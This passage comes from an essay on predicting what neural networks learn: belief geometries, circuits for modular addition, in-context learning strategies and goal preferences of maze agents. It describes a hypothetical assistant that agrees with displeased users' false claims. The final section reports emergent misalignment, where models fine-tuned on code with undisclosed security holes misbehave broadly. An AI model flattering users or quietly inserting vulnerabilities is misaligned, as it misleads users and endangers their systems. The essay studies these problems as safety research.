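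One run of 100 million steps turned out differently. The probe's error stopped falling, turned upwards and then began to level off, as if the network were settling near the ideal beliefs but not on them. Farrugia-Roberts modelled this by supposing that the activations γ(n) after n steps approach a point α, while the ideal encoding is a short distance δ away, at α + δ:

error(n) = A·n^(−E) − 2(γ(n) − α)·δ + |δ|²

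The first term dominates early on, so the error falls as if the network were heading for the ideal. The error may dip as the network passes near the ideal, and it ends at |δ|². Farrugia-Roberts devised this model after seeing the error turn, and the model correctly predicted that the error would later level off, though a simplified version did not match the curve in detail.

An exact forecast would therefore need to account for the architecture as well as the data. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) begins to do this by deriving the geometry from the partial updates that attention can perform.

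### Separate beliefs about separate things

A greater obstacle is the number of possible combinations of traits in a conversation, which may include the user's mood, expertise, language and purpose. Ten yes-or-no distinctions have 1,024 combinations, so a belief about all of them together takes 1,023 numbers. But if the distinctions remain independent given what the observer sees, ten numbers are enough, one for each.

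In *Transformers learn factored representations* (February 2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested whether a network learns one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five small processes side by side and turned each combination of outputs into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in a token revealed its five parts. A joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in 5 × 2 = 10.

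Covering 95% of the variation in the network's activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. By the same measure, the theoretical figure is 10 for separate beliefs about each process and 135 for a joint belief. Each process also had its own part of the activation space, and these parts were nearly perpendicular to one another. A network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

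Then they replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that keeping a separate belief about each process was no longer enough for the best predictions. If a token looks odd given what the observer believes about one process, it is more likely to be noise, and so it is weaker evidence about the other four. The best predictor would keep track of these connections. Yet at every noise level, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With 20% noise they stayed close to ten, and with more noise they gradually expanded.

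The networks showed this tendency toward separate beliefs even when it made their predictions worse, so it does not follow from the theory of optimal prediction. A forecaster can add it to the theory as an empirical regularity. We don't know whether it holds in large language models, though they have far more to keep track of than they have dimensions.

In a conversation, the parties also respond to each other. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two interacting artificial agents and found separate beliefs about each agent, which could be read out almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one implied by the new belief. This is good evidence that the network used the beliefs,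 although this kind of steering did not work for every process they tried. They also found that merging the agents' actions into broader categories can destroy the separation, so a forecast of a network's features may depend on how finely the data record what each party does.

### Looking for beliefs in language models

All these forecasts start from a known process, but nobody can write down the hidden states of English. In principle, a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states could generate any text, though infinitely many such models would fit the same text equally well. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn beliefs about the smallest such model, which nobody can calculate for natural language.

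In September 2026, Balcells and colleagues worked around this by prompting six existing open language models with long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. In two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could provide. Inserting a different belief moved the model's output towards what that belief implied, while inserting a random one did not.

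The language models learned to track these beliefs from the prompt alone, so this is the best evidence that the theory applies beyond toy networks. But Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict well, and even then the models typically predicted about as well as a predictor that used only the last three to five letters. In three of the four families, the probes also scored surprisingly well on strings in which each letter was independent of the rest, so part of the high R² must come from easy access to recent letters. The interventions also don't show whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions, because a new belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities too.

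Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, did something similar with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Llama 3.2's beliefs about the average lay along a curved path. Moving its activations in a straight line from "average 300" towards "average 700" produced predictions that were centred on 500 but spread far too widely. Following the curve kept the spread about right. A point halfway along the straight line may represent doubt about which of the two averages is correct, rather than confidence in the value between them.

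Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to ordinary prose. While the language model Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Because Jerpelea controlled this process, the ideal belief about the hidden variable was known for every token.

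A new transformer trained only on this text encoded the belief with an R² of 0.49. The probe identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. But another transformer, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the effects of each direction, and only about 0.08 came from learning how the directions followed one another.

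The network's average activations for the eight directions gave better evidence that it had learned the ring. Jerpelea computed these averages only from text before the first switch, so that no previous direction could affect them, and tried fitting a circle to them in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best in this network but did not stand out in either control network. The order of a hidden variable's changes had shaped the representation of its values, much as the calendar arranges the months. Jerpelea did not intervene on the representation, so it isn't clear that the network uses it.

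Only *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, April 2026) looked for beliefs about variables that natural text already contains. Levinson grouped the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 9B and searched for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shapes that beliefs about three or four possible states would fill. The search found 13 candidates. Three randomly assembled groups also passed the geometric screening and served as controls.

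A triangle can appear because different items respond to different contexts, even if the model doesn't represent any mixture of states. Levinson therefore checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single item did. Five candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the controls did. Steering was less informative, because one random group scored 0.358, higher than all but one of the real candidates.

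That candidate scored 0.419 and was the only one to pass both tests. It seemed to distinguish first-, second- and third-person text, but a second language model, used as a judge, could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. The prediction advantage also disappeared in the middle of the triangle, where the model should be most uncertain and a mixture should help most. The candidate is promising enough to study further, but it is weak evidence of a belief.

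Researchers knew the correct belief only in the studies where they had supplied the hidden variable themselves, so the one search for a natural variable had no correct belief to compare with. A more decisive experiment would estimate from a training corpus how a natural variable changes, predict its geometry, and check that prediction in a model trained on the corpus. Jerpelea proposes doing this for a variable such as syntax in OLMo, an open language model.

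According to the theory, if the assistant's displeased users go on to write differently, a network trained to continue conversations can predict better by tracking their displeasure. Whether it will track displeasure depends on how much this improves its predictions compared with whatever else it could represent in the same space, which nobody can yet calculate.

Training on thumbs up and thumbs down changes the problem further, because it rewards good choices instead of good predictions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result for agents that act. To do well across suitable bets on the future, an agent must distinguish in memory between histories that give future outcomes different probabilities. But if the bets all pay even odds, the agent only has to track which outcome is more likely, so it can treat a 60% chance and a 90% chance alike. In the same way, an assistant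 might only have to track roughly how displeased the user is.

### Whether the network learned the belief and uses it

A successful probe may not even show that training did anything. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on four-state processes that varied in how clearly the symbols revealed the state. In the intermediate version, a probe recovered the beliefs with an error of 0.0246 from the trained network and 0.0247 from an identical untrained one. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A probe given just the last four symbols did better than either, with an error of 0.0114. An untrained transformer still passes on information about recent symbols, and the probe can apparently recover the beliefs from that.

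A high probe score therefore needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network. The Mess3 result still stands, because the probe's error there fell substantially during training. In the same intermediate version, training improved how well the activations revealed the process's movements between states. Swapping in activations from a different state changed the output about 11 times as much as swapping in activations from the same state, so the network was using some of this information.

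In other cases, there is no clear evidence that the model uses what a probe decodes. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examined models that choose flights for a user while learning the user's preferences. Probes could decode beliefs about these preferences, but errors in the decoded beliefs did not significantly predict errors in the models' choices. The probes therefore could not show whether the beliefs affected the choices. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for truthfulness into sparse-autoencoder features. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove behaviour. Features selected partly by their level of activity changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often.

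*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies networks that complete strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder tasks. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4 points.

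As the theory requires, the network had access to the identity of the open bracket, mainly by attending back to that bracket when the network needed to close it. Further interventions suggested that the depth information helps direct this attention. A probe would have detected both depth and bracket type, but it would not have revealed that the answer depended on a single connection.

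## The case for predicting circuits

The main reason to predict circuits rather than features is that two networks can have the same features but use them differently, and how they use them determines how they behave on new inputs. For example, a forecaster who correctly predicted that the bracket-matching networks would encode both depth and bracket type would still not know how the networks reach their answers.

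Suppose two versions of the assistant both encode whether the user is displeased and whether the facts are uncertain. In one, displeasure always pushes the answer towards agreement. In the other, it does so only when the facts are uncertain. If displeased users in the training data only ever disputed uncertain facts, the two versions can behave identically on all of it. They differ when a displeased user disputes a settled fact, such as the boiling point of water. A description of the computation can distinguish the two versions, but a list of their features or their behaviour on the training data can't.

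Nobody can make that forecast for an assistant yet. The best evidence that circuits are predictable at all comes from a much smaller task, modular addition.

### Adding on a clock face

Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. You can get this result by adding angles. Each hour is 30° further round the clock, which puts 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°. Their sum is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

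A network can store a position on a circle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. It can then add the angles by multiplying and adding coordinates:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is where 2 lies. To choose an answer, the network gives each hour c the score

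cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) · cos c + sin(a + b) · sin c

This is 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for one and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. With so many numbers on one circle, the right answer scores barely higher than its neighbours, which score 0.998. The network separates them better by using several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a turn. A wrong answer eight places away still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35. Only the right answer scores high on every circle, so it stands out when the network adds the scores.

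The transformer used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the transformer relies almost entirely on these five frequencies.

The network was trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised them within about 1,400 steps, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until roughly step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 the loss was flat on both the training pairs and the others, so the network's behaviour gave no sign that the circuit for adding angles was gradually forming inside it. Nanda and colleagues could see the circuit forming only because they already knew its finished form,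 and they had no way to predict when the accuracy would jump.

Researchers have since found related circuits in other settings. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a model that generates images uses the same trigonometric identities to add numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines modular multiplication, where earlier analyses had found a dense mixture of all frequencies. The mixture appeared because the numbers were in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their places in this list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5. The ordinary product is 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered this way, the transformer's circuit is again addition on circles. A correct forecast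 of a circuit could therefore look false to someone who analysed the network in the wrong coordinates.

### The family and the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained the same design from five random seeds. Every run learned to add angles, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies used, out of 56 possible |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
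| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

A forecast that the network would add angles on a few circles would have been right all five times, while a forecast that it would use frequency 14 would have been right once. A theory of these circuits therefore has to explain why training always produces this family and what decides which members appear.

The family needs explaining because other weights would also work. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) built a network that gets every sum right without using a small set of waves. They argued that training avoids such solutions because their margin is smaller. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, on the pair where this difference is smallest, with the total size of the weights held fixed. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty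 on large weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best network under the training objective approaches the largest possible value.

For a network with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input, the calculation reduces to comparing the ways each neuron can divide its weights among frequencies. Each frequency contributes the product of three amplitudes, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output, and the squares of all the amplitudes must add up to a fixed total. If that total is 1 and a neuron puts all of it into one frequency, each amplitude is 0.577 and the product is 0.192. If the neuron splits the total evenly between two frequencies, each product is 0.068, and the two add up to 0.136. Every neuron in the best network therefore uses a single frequency.

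The network as a whole must use all the frequencies. Modulo 113, adding the 56 waves with equal weight gives 56 at the right answer and exactly −0.5 at every wrong one, so all the wrong answers fall equally far below the right one.

The proof assumes that the network trains on every pair, has at least 448 neurons for addition modulo 113, uses an unusual penalty on its weights and reaches the best possible solution. Networks that Morwani and colleagues trained under these conditions matched the prediction. With the more usual ReLU step and an ordinary penalty, each neuron typically had about 90% of its power in one frequency. But the transformers in the table used only three to five frequencies, not all 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in earlier work, simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies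 as there are numbers, while transformers used far fewer. So the theorem's prediction that each neuron uses one frequency seems to hold more widely than its prediction that the network uses all of them.

### The order in which the parts appear

Margin maximisation describes where training ends. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, described how a two-layer network gets there if its starting weights are very small. At first every neuron is dormant, which means that its weights are so close to zero that it hardly affects the output. While dormant, each neuron turns towards the direction that increases its utility:

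utility = average over inputs of (the neuron's output · the remaining error)

The first neuron to build up enough utility grows suddenly, and the loss drops. The active neurons then adjust to one another until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons start turning towards whatever would now reduce it. The loss curve looks like a staircase, and the network learns a new feature at each drop.

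In modular addition, the order in which the network learns features depends on how the developer represents the numbers. Kunin and colleagues used a fixed list of values, shifted by *a* places to represent the number *a*. Such a list is a sum of waves, and the theory predicts that the network will learn these waves from strongest to weakest. They tested this on addition modulo 20, with a list made of waves of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, respectively. The network learned them in that order. The theory also gives a minimum waiting time before the network learns each new frequency, proportional to 1/strength³. Halving a wave's strength makes this minimum eight times as long, if the dormant neurons are the same size when the wait begins.

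The usual way to present a number is as a list with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. That list contains every frequency at equal strength, so nothing in the data favours 14 over 15. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that in a two-layer network the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner depends on how large each one is in the random starting weights and how well its phases line up there. Before training, then, someone who knows only the data and the architecture can predict the family, and someone who can also see the starting weights could in principle predict the frequencies too.

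Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the theory from clocks to any finite group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a clock hand or the possible shuffles of five cards. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't break down into smaller ones. For clock arithmetic, the irreducible representations are the waves. Marchetti and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with tiny starting weights learns one of these at a time (apart from complex ones, which come in pairs), choosing at each stage the one with the largest value of

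strength^(k+1) / (C · n)^((k−1)/2)

Here k is the number of operations to combine, n is the size of the matrices, C is 1 for real representations and 2 for complex ones, and the strength again depends on how the inputs are presented. With the usual presentation all the strengths are equal, so smaller matrices come first. The shuffles of five cards have real representations of size 1 and size 4. The size 1 representation has only twice the priority of the size 4 one when there are two shuffles to combine, but 16 times the priority when there are five. This helps explain why earlier researchers, who studied pairs of operations, had trouble seeing the order they suspected.

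The proof assumes full-batch training on all sequences, a polynomial activation and neurons that stay with their representation once they become active. Its greatest limitation is depth. For a clock with ten positions, Marchetti and colleagues' construction for a two-layer network uses 30 neurons to add two numbers and 480 to add five. A recurrent network can avoid this growth by combining the numbers one at a time, and a deep network can avoid it by combining them in pairs and then combining the results. All three designs can use the same representations, so a forecast of their features would be the same even though they perform the steps in different orders. Marchetti and colleagues proved that efficient weights exist for the recurrent and deep networks, but not that training finds them, though they have some supporting evidence from trained recurrent networks. For deep networks, the theory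 therefore gives firmer grounds for predicting the features than the circuit.

### Clocks and pizzas

A change in architecture may also change the computation but leave the circles in place. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that transformers very similar to those of Nanda and colleagues often add in another way, which it calls the pizza algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the steps. The network places both numbers on a circle, as before, but averages their coordinates instead of multiplying them. For 8 and 6 on the ordinary clock, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, the same as 60°, which is again the position of 2.

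The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. The average of 1 and 1 is at 30°, for example, and doubling both 30° and 210° leads to the same place. The final score for an answer c is

|cos((a − b)/2)| · cos(a + b − c)

The clock algorithm lacks the first factor. This factor makes the pizza algorithm less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, and makes it fail when they are opposite each other. For example, the midpoint between 8 and 2 on a clock is its centre, so every answer gets a score of zero. A network can compensate by using other frequencies, at which the same two numbers are not opposite.

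Both algorithms start with the same circles and can give the right answers, but their outputs differ in confidence on particular input pairs. *The Clock and the Pizza* found sharp switches between the two algorithms as the network's width and attention strength changed. A forecast that left out these settings could predict the features correctly but get the computation wrong.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they grouped all the neurons that share a representation and compared the shapes each group forms, across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with learned attention implement the same algorithm. Part of the disagreement is presumably about how finely to divide algorithms. A forecaster can avoid that question by predicting something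 measurable, such as whether the score of the right answer will depend on a − b.

### Two readings of the same shuffles

For larger groups, researchers have disagreed about what the circuit is even after training. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which aims to compute the end point of training beforehand, studies networks that learn to combine shuffles of five objects. There are 120 shuffles and 14,400 ordered pairs, and the network trains on 40% of the pairs. The other 8,640 are new combinations of the same shuffles, so the network can get them right only by learning the rule.

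*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains such networks using representations. As Morwani and colleagues summarise it, the network turns the two shuffles into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by how well that answer's matrix cancels the product. This is a natural extension of adding angles.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead explains them by cosets. For example, the 24 shuffles of four cards divide into four sets of six, called cosets, according to where the fourth card ends up. One set leaves the fourth card where it was, and each of the others comes from following those six shuffles with one fixed further shuffle. A network could find the combined shuffle by working out which coset it belongs to, one card at a time. Knowing where the fourth card ends up leaves six possibilities, adding the third card leaves two, and adding the second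 leaves one.

The theory of margins does not settle whether the network multiplies matrices or sorts shuffles into cosets. It predicts, for groups including the shuffles of five objects, that each neuron's weights will lie within a single representation, and Morwani and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks. But weights that depend only on where the fourth of four cards ends up also lie within a single representation, apart from a constant, so the prediction is correct in either case.

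Researchers later tried to decide between the readings by turning explanations into proofs. An explanation that captures how the weights work should help prove that the network gets at least a certain share of the pairs right, with less work than running all of them. An explanation that supports only a weak guarantee has probably left out something that matters. This test can rule out a bad explanation, but more than one circuit may still fit the same network.

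### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A simplified version has a fully known right answer, so theorists can ask which strategy training will produce. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers x and y related by a hidden slope, plus some noise, and the model must predict y for one more x. (In the actual experiments x has several dimensions.)

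Suppose the training prompts used only the slopes 1 and 3. A model could memorise these slopes and use whichever fits the examples better, or it could estimate the slope from the examples in each prompt. Both strategies give roughly the same answer when the slope is 3. But if the examples have a new slope of 2.2, the memorising model still answers as though the slope were 3, while the other model uses a slope close to 2.2. A developer would want to know in advance which strategy the model will learn.

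Kunin and colleagues predict how the circuit forms in a transformer consisting only of simplified attention, without the usual nonlinearity. The attention heads learn the directions in which x varies most, one head and one direction at a time, and the loss drops with each new direction. This prediction is about identifiable parts of a network, but a model of this kind can't express the memorising strategy, so the theory can't predict when a model will switch to it.

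*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows how to predict the switch by analysing kernel machines, which learn how to weight a fixed set of features but never learn new ones. As the amount of data grows, these machines first learn the average training task, then something close to the general strategy, and finally the memorising one. Their error on new tasks therefore falls and then rises. In effect, the general strategy is an unfinished version of memorisation. The theory closely matched experiments on kernel machines, with no curve fitted to the training runs.

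According to the theory, memorising depends on fine details of how the training tasks are distributed, beyond their average and spread. Turnbull and Simon tested this in transformers by removing some of those details while keeping the number of tasks the same, and the transformers took substantially longer to memorise. This forecast is coarse, but a developer could act on it by changing the training data.

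Turnbull and Simon's result also raises a problem for the view that circuits are the right target. Most earlier explanations of the switch involve a memorising circuit that competes with a general one. Turnbull and Simon predict the strategy without mentioning circuits, and their kernel machines cannot form any. A strategy already specifies what the model will do on new tasks, so a forecaster who can predict it directly may not need to predict the circuit. Predicting the circuit would still help someone who wanted to know which part of the model to monitor or change.

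### From small tasks to language models

Checking a forecast about a language model's circuit requires finding the circuit first. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits the weights of a small, four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. It trains the split so that only a few pieces should matter for any given input, and so that removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged. Two pieces may cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. To catch such cases, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

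Braun and colleagues used the pieces to trace how the model produces some of its outputs, and they rewrote the part involved in predicting emoticons. They argue that methods based on activations make it harder to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar data, because such methods replace the model's calculations with simpler substitutes. Their method needs a trained model, so it can't forecast anything by itself, but researchers could use it to check someone else's forecast.

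Modular addition and card shuffling are tiny tasks, and one may reasonably doubt that we can learn much about an assistant from them. Nanda and colleagues made a similar point about their own work. Their network solved its task with a single circuit, which still took a great deal of manual effort to understand. Larger models have more and larger circuits.

Simon and colleagues reply that sciences often begin with cases simple enough to solve. Physicists learned a great deal from the hydrogen atom, although most matter is more complicated. Some direct evidence also supports this reply. Marchetti and colleagues point out that other researchers have found similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic, though nobody had trained those models specifically to add on a clock. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that the smooth improvement of large models may consist of many small steps like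 the ones in their theory.

The reply works well for arithmetic inside language models, where the task is the same. It is weaker for everything else, partly because Simon and colleagues themselves expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If so, a theory that succeeds in such a case may not apply to large models.

Apart from their size, the small tasks are easier to predict because all their right answers are known. Theories of modular addition derive the circuit from the symmetry of the complete table of answers. No such table exists for how an assistant should answer a displeased user, and the thumbs-up ratings cover only a sample of the conversations it will have. If those ratings fit both an assistant that is always swayed by displeasure and one that is swayed only when the facts are uncertain, a forecaster would have to work out which of the two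 computations training favours.

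## The case for predicting behavioural dispositions

A forecaster who can't tell which of two computations training will favour may still be able to predict how the assistant will behave. An insurer can estimate how many 19-year-old drivers will crash next year without knowing anything about their nervous systems, because it has records of earlier drivers. Similarly, a forecaster with records of earlier training runs could look for regularities connecting what went into a run with how the resulting network behaved.

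There is a strong case for predicting behaviour. The company worries that the assistant will agree with users' false claims, and a circuit matters to the company only because of what it makes the assistant do. People can also check a forecast of behaviour without agreeing on what a feature or a circuit is. They can ask the assistant questions and count its answers, whereas researchers still disagree about how a network that combines shuffles computes its results.

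The case for predicting dispositions depends on behaviour being regular enough to forecast, especially out of distribution. Studies of small agents in mazes provide the most complete evidence that it can be.

### What maze agents prefer

Jason Brown and Edward Young trained 298 of these agents, from 190 training pipelines, for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). Each agent is a network that takes a picture of an eight-by-eight maze as input and outputs a move. The maze contains a goal object with one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded moves more likely. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. Each stage of training lasted three million steps, during which the maze changed repeatedly but the goal stayed the same.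 Some agents had a second stage, usually with a different goal. In some stages the maze also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

Training an agent to reach red crosses doesn't reveal whether it pursues crosses or red things. To find out, Brown and Young put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps, over 100 runs for each pair. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no training goal had, which made 276 test environments.

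Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. An agent could have favoured crosses over rings, rings over diamonds, and diamonds over crosses. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a single score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. The scores came from the trained agents' own choices, so this isn't a forecast. But it makes forecasting much easier, because one could predict 24 scores instead of 276 separate preferences.

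The scores also varied systematically with training. Shape usually mattered more than colour. For example, an agent trained on red crosses mostly went for crosses, although one trained on red diamonds mostly went for red things. In agents trained in two stages, features of the first goal kept much of their value after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have.

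### A training run with ten numbers

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, simulates training using ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, instead of the agent's 4.8 million weights.

It describes an object by a list φ with ten entries: a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

Here w holds the ten numbers that training changes, and S is a fixed table of saliencies. The diagonal entries of S set how easily each feature gains value, and the other entries let training on one feature affect the value of another. In a maze with objects A and B, the predicted chance that the agent reaches A first is

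P(A) = e^(v_A) / (1 + e^(v_A) + e^(v_B))

where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

The simulated run repeatedly adjusts w to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. This alone would push the goal's value up for ever, so the method adds a bonus for randomness, with strength τ. If the goal is the only object in the maze, each adjustment to w is then proportional to

(1 − τv) · σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

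where v is the goal's value and σ(v) is the chance that the agent reaches it. The middle factor is always positive, so learning stops when v reaches 1/τ, the target value. Until then w keeps moving in the direction Sᵀφ. A forecaster can therefore calculate roughly where a stage of training will end without simulating the steps:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

The numerator is the amount by which the goal's value falls short of the target. Geometrically, the change in w is a projection, because it moves w to the nearest point where the goal has its target value. Training in several stages is a series of projections.

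Suppose the goal is a red cross, and the saliency is 1 for crosses and 0.5 for red. Neither feature affects the other, the target value is 2 and everything starts at zero. Then Sᵀφ is (1, 0.5), its squared length is 1.25 and the fraction is 2/1.25 = 1.6, so w moves to (1.6, 0.8). Multiplying by the saliencies again gives a value of 1.6 for the cross shape and 0.4 for red, which add up to the target of 2. The shape is worth four times as much as the colour, although its saliency is only twice as high, because saliency affects both how fast a feature is learned and how much it then counts. If blue and rings are still worth nothing, an agent that meets a blue cross and a red ring should reach the cross first 67% of the time, the ring 20% and neither 13%.

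Now suppose the same agent then trains on red rings, and rings also have a saliency of 1. A red ring is already worth 0.4, so its value has to rise by only 1.6 to reach 2. Rings end up worth 1.28, red rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and crosses stay at 1.6. In the real agents too, the old shape kept its value, the shared colour gained value, and the new shape gained less than it would have from scratch. A red cross is now worth 2.32 and a red ring 2, so the agent should prefer its old goal to the one it has just been trained to reach. If the stages had come in the opposite order, it would prefer the ring. If the goals had shared no feature, the order would have made no difference in this example. Brown and Young saw strong order effects only in agents whose goals shared a feature.

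The method resembles a 1972 model of animal learning, which explains why an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that comes with the light.

### How good the maze forecasts are

Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters (the saliencies, τ and the starting value) to the observed choices and used the same values for all the agents. They compared the method with a memoryless version, which uses only the last stage of training, and an order-blind version, which treats the two stages as simultaneous. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

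| Method | Fitted and tested on all agents | Tested on held-out pipelines | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order-blind | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

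The memoryless version does much worse, so a forecaster needs to know an agent's history as well as its latest goal. The order of that history matters much less, at least on average. The most impressive result is in the fourth column, where a model fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the choices of agents with two. A developer would want this from a forecast, since a new pipeline often adds a stage to an old one.

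For comparison, Brown and Young fitted feature values directly to each agent's own choices, which gives the best score possible for any method that adds up the values of separate features. That score is 0.125, so latent policy gradients close about 89% of the gap between it and the score for equal chances. In pairs with a clear preference, the method picked the right object 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. These two accuracy figures come from the fit to all the agents, but the errors on held-out pipelines were barely larger.

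The limits are considerable. Brown and Young used one network design, one learning rule and one kind of maze. They trained each agent from a single seed, so their results give little idea of how much two runs of the same pipeline would differ. The 57 numbers came from earlier outcomes, so a forecaster with a new design would probably have to train many agents before predicting the next one. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and the researchers supplied the list of features themselves. This was easy for coloured shapes, but nobody has such a list for conversations. A forecaster would have to guess that "the user is displeased" belongs on it, and so would still have to predict features.

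### Bad advice and insecure code

Language models have dispositions too, and training can change them in ways that surprise the people training them. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Li and colleagues, the discovery was accidental. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further on a smaller dataset) on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The resulting models also misbehaved when answering questions unrelated to code.

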